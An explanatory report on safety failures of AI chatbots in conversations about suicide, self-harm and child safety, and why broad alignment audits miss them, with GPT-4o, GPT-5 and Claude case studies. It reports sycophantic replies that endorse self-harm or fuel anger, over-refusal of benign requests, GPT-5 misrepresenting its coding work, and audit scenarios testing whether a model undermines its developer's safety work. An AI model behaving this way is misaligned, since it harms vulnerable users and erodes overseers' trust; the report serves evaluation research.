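# Safety Failures in Conversations about Suicide, Self-Harm and Child Safety: How Targeted Tests Find Them and What Repairs Them

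## What counts as a safety failure in these conversations?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose programs that reply in text to whatever a person writes. People use them for homework, code and letters, and many also confide in them, some while thinking about suicide or about hurting themselves. Users include children and a few adults who mean to harm children. A safety failure in these conversations is a reply, or a series of replies, that adds to the danger or fails to address it when a sensible human helper would have noticed and acted.

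Developers test for these failures before they release a model. They run broad alignment evaluations, which check the model's general conduct across many kinds of situations for problems such as deception, sabotage and help with misuse. They also run targeted conversational tests, which each cover one sensitive domain and have their own grading criteria. A model can do well on a broad evaluation and badly on a targeted one, and many people are exposed to its failures when that happens. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to chatbots to fill a gap in mental health care. They add that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment.

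### The basic terms

Suppose a man asks a chat app late at night for help wording an email to his manager. A few messages later, he mentions that he has stopped seeing his friends, then says his family would be better off without him. He next asks how to write a simple will.

The model is the program that writes the replies. The man reaches it through a consumer app, and before his first message the company gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Another business could build the same model into its own product through the API, the interface for developers, which does not include the app's system prompt by default. The man's same four messages might therefore get a different answer there. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the app's system prompt than through the API alone.

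Most of the model's behavior in such a conversation comes from post-training, the stage after it has learned from bulk text, when developers shape how it acts as an assistant. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for this, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company defines "appropriate" partly from people's stated preferences and partly from its own ideas about Claude's character.

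A single-turn test grades the reply to one message with no earlier conversation. If the model sees only the question about the will, a short, friendly guide to wills is a good answer. The same guide is a serious failure in a multi-turn test, which grades the model over the whole conversation. Single-turn tests usually report the harmless response rate, which is the share of risky messages to which the model gives no harmful reply. Multi-turn tests usually report the appropriate response rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. A high harmless response rate is weak evidence that a model would respond well to the man with the will, because none of his messages is a risky request on its face.

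Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has more than 300 pages, about three of which deal with suicide and self-harm. The company reported some regressions there, meaning that the new model did worse than an earlier one on the same behaviour.

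### What clinicians expect of a first reply

Passive suicidal thoughts are a wish to be dead without any intention of acting, while active ones are thoughts of killing oneself. A person with suicidal intent means to act, and may have a plan or have begun preparing. Clinicians use the term "non-suicidal self-injury" for deliberately injuring one's own body without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. It is more common than suicide, but the term can mislead, because past self-injury and past suicide attempts are the most reliable signs of future risk. A chatbot usually has no access to that history.

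The boundaries between these categories are unclear even in written definitions. One glossary entry in the primer counts any thought of taking one's own life as active, while another requires intent or a plan. People also move between categories in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation, so a label that fits the third message may be wrong by the tenth.

Saltz, a researcher, and Leibowicz, who directs the Partnership's work on AI, trust and society, wrote a summary of clinical practice, not a clinical guideline. Its most useful model for a chatbot is probably "Question, Persuade, Refer", a routine that crisis hotlines use and trainers also teach to the public. The helper asks plainly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested treating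 chatbots as lay helpers of this kind rather than as an emergency service.

People have to recognise the risk before they can ask about it, and the signs are often indirect. Researchers have tied two such signs, feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from others, to a desire for suicide. The man in the example voiced both.

A helper should also leave harmful detail out of the reply. The closest clinical practice is means restriction, the part of a safety plan that makes the means of suicide harder for a person to reach. Giving information about methods works against it.

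Clinicians care how a helper directs someone to human help. In a "warm handoff", the helper connects the person directly to a service and passes on what the service needs to know. Giving only a phone number is a cold referral, and it is not a safety plan either. For adolescents with depression and anxiety, research has found warm handoffs considerably more effective than electronic referrals.

Anthropic asks for much the same in its published protocol on suicide and self-harm. Claude should respond with empathy and stay supportive while referring people to trained helpers and encouraging them to contact someone they trust. It should not diagnose them or act as a therapist.

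Turning these expectations into a grading list requires choices. In a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, described in the primer, four licensed mental health professionals settled on five desirable behaviours: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource, and inviting them to keep talking. A reply could include all five without asking whether the person has a plan, which is the first step in the hotline routine.

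### Four kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is giving dangerous information. In a 2025 RAND study that the primer summarises, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide. ChatGPT and Claude tended to directly answer questions about how lethal a method is. Replies can also fail by being longer and more detailed than is desirable, as Anthropic noted of Claude Opus 5 in some conversations about reducing harm.

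A model can also miss the risk. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with child safety, and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine assessed four leading chatbots in conversations about teenagers' mental health. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit crisis messages but consistently failed when symptoms emerged gradually, because they did not connect each message to the earlier ones. Those models are now a year old, and developers have since worked on the problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), for example, describes updates meant to catch subtle or evolving cues.

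Replies that sound caring but do harm are harder to spot. For example, a person may write that self-harm is the only thing that calms them. A therapist trained in dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for self-injury, would acknowledge that the injury serves a purpose for that person and then teach other ways to serve the same purpose. A reply that offers only the acknowledgement amounts to agreement that self-harm works. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A skilled clinician validates the person's pain and gently questions the conclusion they draw from it.

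Diagnosing the user is also a safety failure. A diagnosis can make a person feel understood, but the model has not examined them. Another failure is strengthening a person's fear of seeking help. Many people hide suicidal thoughts because they dread forced hospitalisation or a visit from the police, and a sympathetic reply that confirms this fear may close off the one route to care. Still, a model cannot honestly dismiss the fear, because it has some basis. People with lived experience who were consulted for the primer said that involuntary rescue can go badly, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

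Last, a model may refuse people who need an answer. Over-refusal means declining a request that is appropriate to answer even though its subject is sensitive. In the RAND study, Gemini refused to give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name good online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. A model can also fail this way mid-conversation if it gives a crisis number and stops engaging. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that abandoning a person at that point may itself be harmful. They cite Judd and colleagues (2025), who found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, which is the opposite of what clinicians would want.

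Fixing one of these failures can easily cause another. A model that refuses every message containing the word "suicide" won't give out dangerous information in reply, but it will also refuse to help a bereaved parent. Anthropic therefore sorts its single-turn test messages into clearly concerning requests, benign ones (such as questions about suicide prevention research) and ambiguous ones (such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress). Its multi-turn tests check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, and whether it refuses or shares too much.

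### Two problems called child safety

"Child safety" covers two very different problems. In the first, an adult user seeks help to harm children, who are not part of the conversation. The model has to refuse this user while still helping the parents, teachers and survivors who ask about abuse for good reasons.

In the other, the child is the user. A reply that would suit an adult may then be a failure, so the developer first has to work out whether the user is a child. Anthropic requires users of its app to be 18 or over, asks them to confirm it, and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It finds some of these accounts with a classifier, a small separate model that flags conversations in which users give their age as under 18. OpenAI admits teenagers. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate teen version for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom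 the system estimates to be under 18. Outside testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute rated that version an "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026. Neither approach settles whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should get the same protections, or how much a parent should be able to see.

### How many people are affected

The best public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of users in a given week, and the share of messages, that show signs of three problems. The last column below applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

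| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate people per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide: explicit indicators of potential planning or intent (for messages, explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

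Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, and mania brings grandiose ideas, raised energy and less need for sleep, according to the health bodies cited in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI counts emotional reliance only when a person shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Some people fall into more than one of these categories, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

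The definitions matter especially for the suicide row, because its count includes only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent. It would probably exclude the man asking about a will and many of the other people multi-turn tests are meant to protect.

All the figures are fragile because these cases are rare. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned that its estimates might change materially. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 150 are truly at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight is right. A small change in the error rate would change the total number of flags a lot.

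OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that use of ChatGPT has kept growing, so the headcounts are probably too low by now. But applying the 2025 percentages to the 2026 user base would be guesswork, because both the users and the models have changed.

### What developers and clinicians still dispute

A test needs a right answer, but in these conversations experts often disagree about what that answer is. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies were desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

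Nearly everyone accepts that a chatbot should offer crisis resources, according to a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz, but the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts and self-harm, what an appropriate response includes, or when and how to pass a person on to human support. They prepared the primer for a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York office, which brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and research, along with people who had lived through suicidal crises. They published a lightly revised version in May.

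Partnership on AI's primer *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* reports that participants debated whether a chatbot should actively keep a person in crisis talking. Company practice differs. OpenAI has ChatGPT offer grounding exercises, which steady a person by turning their attention to their surroundings. The primer says Google redirects high-risk messages to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, but its appendix includes a February 2026 reply from Gemini that offers a list of coping techniques to someone asking about self-harm. One sample proves little, but it suggests that written policy is a poor guide to what a user will see.

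Clinicians also disagree about whether to sort people by risk at all. According to Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre who is quoted in the primer, only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Someone labelled "high-risk" may therefore face unwanted intervention when they are no longer in acute distress, and people who have not disclosed their plans may be labelled "low-risk". A rubric (the written criteria by which a grader scores a conversation) that rewards a model for rating risk correctly assumes that people should be sorted by risk, which some clinicians dispute.

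Escalation is just as unsettled. In early 2026, no company was known to be passing self-harm cases to the police or connecting users directly to a human helper. OpenAI said it did not involve the police because of privacy. Clinicians may have a duty to break confidentiality when a risk is imminent, but whether chatbots should have a similar duty remains an open question. Partnership on AI's later analysis, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, adds that the clinical guidance everyone draws on was written for conversations between two people, and that some users prefer talking to the AI and do not want a handoff.

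Each developer currently writes its own rubric, and its score measures how often the model met that rubric's criteria. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that this is not good enough for a problem this large, and they made a shared industry benchmark a near-term priority.

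## Which models passed general tests and failed here?

Three releases show how a model can look good to its developer and still respond badly to people in distress. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update flattered users. It launched GPT-5 that August and only later measured how badly the model handled delusions and emotional dependence. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 knowing that the model was weak in long conversations about self-harm. Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers, so it is detailed but not independent.

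### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had updated the personality of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, several times in a year. The update that reached all users on 25 April made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such responses could seriously harm the man in the earlier example, who wrote that his family would be better off without him.

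The habits came from training. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such feedback can favour agreeable replies. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

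Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, though they included some questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

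The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use, which are close to what the new training signal rewarded. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well on these measures.

Only the hands-on testing gave a hint of the fault. Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of launch decisions. The company weighed the testers' vague unease against good quantitative results and decided to launch, which it later wrote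 was "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was a problem. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

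OpenAI gave no score for how the withdrawn update handled conversations about suicide. The case is good evidence of a gap in the company's testing, but it provides little information about how many vulnerable people got a harmful reply.

### GPT-5, August 2025

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it had a sycophancy test and had used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on the test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

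Most of the general results were favorable. Recent models did so well on OpenAI's standard test of requests for forbidden content that the company planned to stop publishing the results. On coding tasks with a built-in obstacle, the reasoning version of GPT-5 misrepresented what it had done 17% of the time, down from its predecessor's 47%. Results were more mixed on a harder set of multi-turn conversations, where the main GPT-5 model did better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice but worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content.

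When OpenAI launched the model, it still had no finished test for emotional dependency or for forms of mental distress such as delusions and mania. It said it was developing these tests with advice from clinicians, and that such problems were hard to measure partly because they seemed to be rare.

The tests were ready by October, and OpenAI ran them on the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model and on a 3 October update trained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores below. Each score is the share of replies in which an AI grader found nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow.

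| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

On the mental health test, nearly three in four replies from the August version broke OpenAI's own rules. For almost two months, ChatGPT's default model had a weakness that OpenAI had not measured. Only the first two tests were new. The self-harm scores were much better from the start, but one in five of the August model's replies still failed the instructions test.

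The two versions scored similarly on most of the general tests, even though the mental health score more than tripled between them. The addendum covers nine other categories of forbidden content, and in eight of them the score changed by 0.08 or less. Scores for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, changed by about 0.03 at most.

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The August scores were therefore bound to be low, and the improvement was likely to look dramatic.

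The update seems to have helped a great deal in real use, but by less than the new tests suggest. Failures on the mental health test fell by about 90% between the two versions, while OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies to mental health conversations in real traffic fell by 65%. For emotional reliance, the reductions were about 95% on the test and an estimated 80% in traffic.

There is good evidence that GPT-5 launched in August with a serious weakness, but only thin evidence that it was worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI's clinicians compared GPT-4o with the improved October version, so their ratings don't show how the August version compared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did compare GPT-4o with an earlier GPT-5. Futurism reported that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 of 120 replies and GPT-4o in 52 of 120. GPT-5 also complied with some requests about self-harm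 and eating disorders that GPT-4o had refused. OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect its October improvements. The gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance, because with so few replies the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points.

OpenAI has included the two new tests in its pre-launch safety review since GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026

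Anthropic already had a targeted multi-turn test for suicide and self-harm when it prepared its June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra classifiers that detect risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of vetted partners without the relevant classifiers. Those classifiers have little to do with self-harm, so differences between the two versions in this domain are probably noise.

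Mythos 5 did well on Anthropic's broad alignment evaluation, which consisted of about 2,900 sessions based on roughly 1,450 written scenarios. In each session, an AI investigator probed Mythos 5, and another model scored its conduct on several dozen qualities, including deception, cooperation with misuse and sycophancy. Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview (an earlier model with restricted access), and better than all other previous Claude models. It also showed the least over-refusal of any recent Claude model.

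The problem didn't show up in the single-turn self-harm test either. Both versions had a harmless response rate above 99%, and neither refused any benign requests through the API. Anthropic's multi-turn test gave very different results, shown here with the company's margins of error.

| Model | Single-turn harmless rate (API) | Multi-turn appropriate rate (API) | Multi-turn appropriate rate (claude.ai app) |
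|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | not in the app |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.60% | 70% (± 13) | not in the app |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

Mythos 5 behaved inappropriately at some point in nearly half of the test conversations when tested through the API with no system prompt. The five single-turn scores were within half a percentage point of one another, while the multi-turn scores spread over 20 points.

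Of the older models in the table, Sonnet 4.6 did worst on the broad evaluation, and Mythos 5 was substantially less susceptible to misuse. But Sonnet 4.6 has the highest multi-turn self-harm score without a system prompt, so a buyer who chose a model for a counselling app by its general alignment results could have picked the wrong one. Multi-turn child-safety scores, by contrast, stayed close to those of earlier models.

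Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and judged Mythos 5 mixed but slightly weaker overall than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. They found one clear improvement over Mythos Preview, which sometimes agreed too readily with absolute statements such as "nothing will change" when people wrote that they felt hopeless or trapped. Mythos 5 more reliably acknowledged the person's feelings without endorsing the distorted belief, and then moved towards something more hopeful.

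The most noticeable decline was in replies to people who wanted to hurt themselves. Mythos 5 more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, and a wider range of them than earlier models had. Clinicians dispute this advice, and Anthropic says research has not shown that it reduces the urge. The model was also more likely than Mythos Preview to introduce a diagnosis the person had not mentioned, for example by describing their distress as depression.

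The model still sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope, and sometimes supported a person's decision to avoid professional help. It made both mistakes about as often as Mythos Preview did. Many of these replies might seem kind in a single exchange, which may be why the single-turn scores stayed so high.

### Is the fall in the self-harm score real?

Anthropic describes the multi-turn result as a regression from Mythos Preview, and the gap is 16 points. Whether that gap could be chance depends on what the ± figures in the table mean. They are very probably 95% confidence intervals, because Anthropic labelled the error bars that way in earlier results from its multi-turn self-harm test and in its June audit charts. If Anthropic repeated the test many times, about 19 out of 20 such intervals would contain the model's true rate.

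The margin also indicates how many conversations Anthropic ran. For a rate *p* measured over *n* independent conversations, the usual approximation is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Mythos 5's rate of 0.54, with a margin of error of 0.14, implies a sample of about 49 conversations (*n* = 1.96² × 0.54 × 0.46 / 0.14²). Each conversation therefore changes the score by about two points, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview is equivalent to about eight conversations.

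The 16-point gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could be chance, because the margin of error on the gap is about 19 points. The standard method for finding that margin is to square the two models' margins, add them and take the square root, which here is √(14² + 13²). The result is larger than either model's own margin but smaller than the two added together, because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

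Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap to Sonnet 4.6, which is 20 points against a combined margin of √(14² + 9²), or about 17. Fable 5's result can serve as a rough check, since it is a second measurement of almost the same thing. Averaging the two versions gives 56%, and the gap to Mythos Preview could still be chance, while the gap to Sonnet 4.6 probably is not.

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent, which may not be true. For Sonnet and Opus models, Anthropic reports the average of runs with and without "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes out before it replies. By the same formula, Sonnet 4.6's margin of 9 points implies about 90 conversations, nearly twice as many as for Mythos 5. If these were the same 50 or so scenarios run in both modes, the second run added less information than the same number of independent conversations would have.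 Widening Sonnet 4.6's margin to allow for this would bring the combined margin to about 19 points, only just below the 20-point gap. If the two models were tested on the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario would be more precise than comparing their totals, but the published totals do not allow this.

An earlier score casts more doubt on the June gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic's May system card for Opus 4.8, published twelve days before the June release, gave Mythos Preview 54% (± 14) on the multi-turn self-harm test, the same score Mythos 5 received in June. Mythos Preview scored 70% in the June card, though Anthropic had announced no change to the model. Anthropic attributes shifts like this to routine updates of its evaluations, but the only update it described for June concerned single-turn tests. The May figure also averaged runs with and without thinking,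 while the June figure used only runs with thinking. Chance could also account for the whole difference.

If we use Mythos Preview's May score, there was no fall. Sonnet 4.6 scored 70% (± 13) in May, and with that score its lead over Mythos 5 would also be within the margin of error. Comparisons with older results, such as Opus 4.5's 86%, are also risky because Anthropic has since switched to a more persuasive simulated user and a slightly stricter grader.

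The scores alone therefore do not prove that Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessor. The expert reading is better evidence of a decline, because the readers identified specific behaviours that had become more common. One of these behaviours, suggesting substitutes for self-harm, had already become more common between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The scores do show that Mythos 5 handled these conversations poorly without a system prompt. Even the top of its interval, 68%, would mean that it failed at some point in about one conversation in three.

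### The decision to release

Anthropic found the problem through targeted tests before release, which is the main difference from the two OpenAI cases. The company rewrote parts of the claude.ai system prompt to address the faults its experts had found, and then released the model on 9 June 2026. It disclosed the regression in the opening summary of the model's system card and said it was working on a training fix for future models.

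There is a good case for that decision. Most individuals talk to Claude through the app, where Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96% of test conversations, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8. That 11-point lead is slightly larger than the combined margin of error of about 9 points. Holding Fable 5 back would have left people in the app with a model that did worse on this test. API users would have gained little from a delay, since Opus 4.8 scored only 61% through the API. Mythos 5, which had the lowest score, went to partners who defend critical software, so few people in crisis would talk to it.

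The main objection is that a person in distress who uses another company's product through the API may get Fable 5 without Anthropic's instructions and have no way of knowing. Anthropic encouraged developers to add comparable safeguards, but without them the model scores 58%. The app's score may also be too high, because Anthropic revised the prompt after its experts read test transcripts, then measured the result with the same kind of test. The prompt also fixed some faults better than others.

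Anthropic's record also counts against it. The company had reported the substitution problem in Opus 4.8, reduced it with a system prompt and left the underlying fix to future training. The next release had the same problem more often. In June, Anthropic again promised to fix it in future training, for at least the second time in two weeks. It has released newer Claude models since. OpenAI, by contrast, treated its April 2025 prompt change as a stopgap and began withdrawing the model the next day. It later wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training. That may be true in general, but Fable 5 gained 38 points from its prompt, far more than chance could explain.

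On balance, releasing Fable 5 in the app looks reasonable, because it handled these conversations better there than the previous model did. Releasing it through the API with only a recommendation is harder to defend. Anthropic already requires businesses that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards, and it could have set a similar condition for products whose users are likely to be in distress.

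## Why do broad alignment evaluations miss these failures?

Broad evaluations miss these failures mainly because few of their scenarios involve a person in distress and their graders check for other kinds of misconduct. Some broad evaluations cover a few risks to users' wellbeing. Even tests specifically about self-harm can miss these failures if each test ends after one reply.

### How a broad audit works

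Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is the broad evaluation that Mythos 5 did well on. In it, an investigator model plays out each scenario with the target (the model under test), and a judge model scores the transcript. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used Mythos Preview as the judge and two investigators, each of which worked through every scenario. One investigator was a version of Opus 4.8 that does not refuse harmful work, which makes it good at drawing out misuse. The other was Mythos 5 itself, which is good at simulating ordinary users.

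The investigator can write the target's system prompt, play the user, invent software tools and their results, and insert replies the target never wrote. It can also rewind or restart, so one session may contain dozens of separate conversations. The scenarios include attempts at misuse, chances for the target to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine use. In 86 of them, the target continues a real work session from a point where it has a good opportunity to undermine Anthropic or its safety work.

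The judge scores nearly every transcript from 1 to 10 on every trait, regardless of topic, so a session about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that a trait's average score depends as much on the mix of scenarios as on how worrying the model is, which makes the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

Several of the traits the judge scores concern wellbeing. They include sycophancy and "encouragement of user delusion", which Anthropic defines as extreme sycophancy involving a broader disconnection from reality. The judge also scores whether the model's actions support the user's flourishing and independence, whether its tone is warm or moralising, and whether it loses good character traits during very long interactions. None of the published definitions mentions suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

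In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that works in much the same way on any company's models. A researcher writes a "seed", a paragraph describing a situation, and the auditor model invents the user and runs the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. Meridian's *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, with conversations of up to 30 turns by default. One seed tests whether the target flatters someone in a manic episode.

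Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, used Petri to run a broad, largely independent test of Mythos 5 before its release. They used 173 seeds and judge models from three companies, and published scores for six traits, including sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all six, including the traits closest to this subject, but it behaved inappropriately in nearly half of Anthropic's self-harm conversations.

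### A small domain vanishes in an average

Suppose a broad evaluation has 200 scenarios, four of them about self-harm, and reports the share that the model handled well. If the model's success rate on self-harm falls by 16 points, which is the reported gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the overall result falls by only

16 × 4/200 = 0.32 points.

When the overall success rate is about 90%, the margin of error on 200 scenarios is about four points, so the evaluation would not reliably detect the change.

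Reporting the four scenarios separately would hardly help, because each is a single conversation worth 25 points, more than a 16-point fall. Even the roughly 50 conversations in Anthropic's targeted test were too few to confirm a fall of that size.

These numbers are only an illustration. Anthropic's description of its audit does not give the number of self-harm scenarios, and the audit averages scores on a scale instead of counting passes. But the same arithmetic applies. If 2% of sessions concerned self-harm and the sycophancy score in those sessions rose by three points on a ten-point scale, the average across all sessions would rise by 0.06 points.

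Averages can also hide large differences within a domain. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users representing five psychological vulnerabilities. Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other chatbots when the user had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but were far riskier than the rest when the user was manic. The researchers argue that a ranking of chatbots can mislead unless it specifies which users a model fails, what those users wanted, and when in the conversation the failure occurred.

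### The graders look for other faults

A model might reply with care but agree that self-harm helps a person cope. This reply isn't deceptive, because the model hides nothing. It also doesn't assist misuse in the usual sense, because the user isn't trying to hurt anyone else. If it names no method, it may not break a content policy either.

Of the traits in Anthropic's audit, sycophancy comes closest to covering these failures, because its definition includes validating bad ideas. A judge could mark the reply down for that, but only if it recognised the idea as bad. Other faults take more clinical knowledge to spot. Suggesting a substitute for self-harm looks like practical help, and describing someone's distress as depression looks like understanding. A judge without clinical criteria might well overlook both faults and credit the model with warmth.

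The same reply can also be harmless to one person and harmful to another. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each of their simulated users one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting reassurance or becoming close to the chatbot. When simulated adults in good mental health had the same aims, the chatbots' behaviour was significantly less concerning. For example, agreeing with someone's reading of events is usually harmless, but it can strengthen a delusion in a person prone to psychosis. The researchers call this pattern a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which a reply that would support most people reinforces the process that keeps a vulnerable person ill. An audit with mostly healthy simulated users would rarely trigger it.

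However, the study also contains evidence that a general score can work in this domain. A judge rated each conversation on 13 mental health risks, and the ratings tended to rise and fall together, with one factor accounting for 62% of the variation. A single broad rating of "concerning behaviour" correlated almost perfectly with that factor (0.97). A second factor, accounting for about 9%, separated harms such as dependence and avoidance from overt harm to others and stigma. A general grader may therefore catch much of the risk if its scenarios include vulnerable people. But the same judge gave all 13 ratings, which probably made them look more alike than they were.

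### Single-turn tests have run out of room

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly full marks. Anthropic's published results for its 2025 models show that single-turn self-harm tests reached this point some time ago.

| Model | Single-turn: appropriate replies to clear risk | Multi-turn: appropriate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
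| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the multi-turn score rose by 30 points and the single-turn score by 1.4. The single-turn score could have risen by at most 2.8 points, because Opus 4.1 had already scored 97.2%. Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on the single-turn test but eight points lower on the multi-turn test.

A saturated test can still reveal a large drop in performance, but only in what it measures. Mythos 5's faults appeared in conversations, so there was no reason to expect its single-turn score to drop. Fixed question sets also become less useful over time because, as Weilnhammer and colleagues note, developers tune their models to score better on them, sometimes without meaning to.

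### Ten turns are not ten single-turn tests

A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so some drop from the single-turn score is inevitable. Fable 5 gave a harmless reply to 99.34% of risky single messages. If a conversation had ten turns, and each reply were as safe as that and independent of the others, the share of conversations with no harmful reply would be

0.9934¹⁰ ≈ 0.94, or 94%.

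Fable 5 scored 58% on the multi-turn test. Ten turns is only an illustration, but at the single-turn rate it would take about 82 replies for the share of clean conversations to fall to 58%, so a different length would not make the explanation work. The margins of error are also too small to account for the gap. The top of Fable 5's multi-turn interval is 72%, while even at the bottom of its single-turn interval, about 91% of ten-reply conversations would be clean.

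The assumption of independence does not matter much either. A conversation fails if any of its replies fails, so the failure rate for ten turns can be at most ten times the rate for one, or 6.6%, however the failures cluster. Fable 5 scored 58%, a failure rate of 42%. Ten independent replies would produce that rate only if each failed about 5.3% of the time, eight times the single-turn rate.

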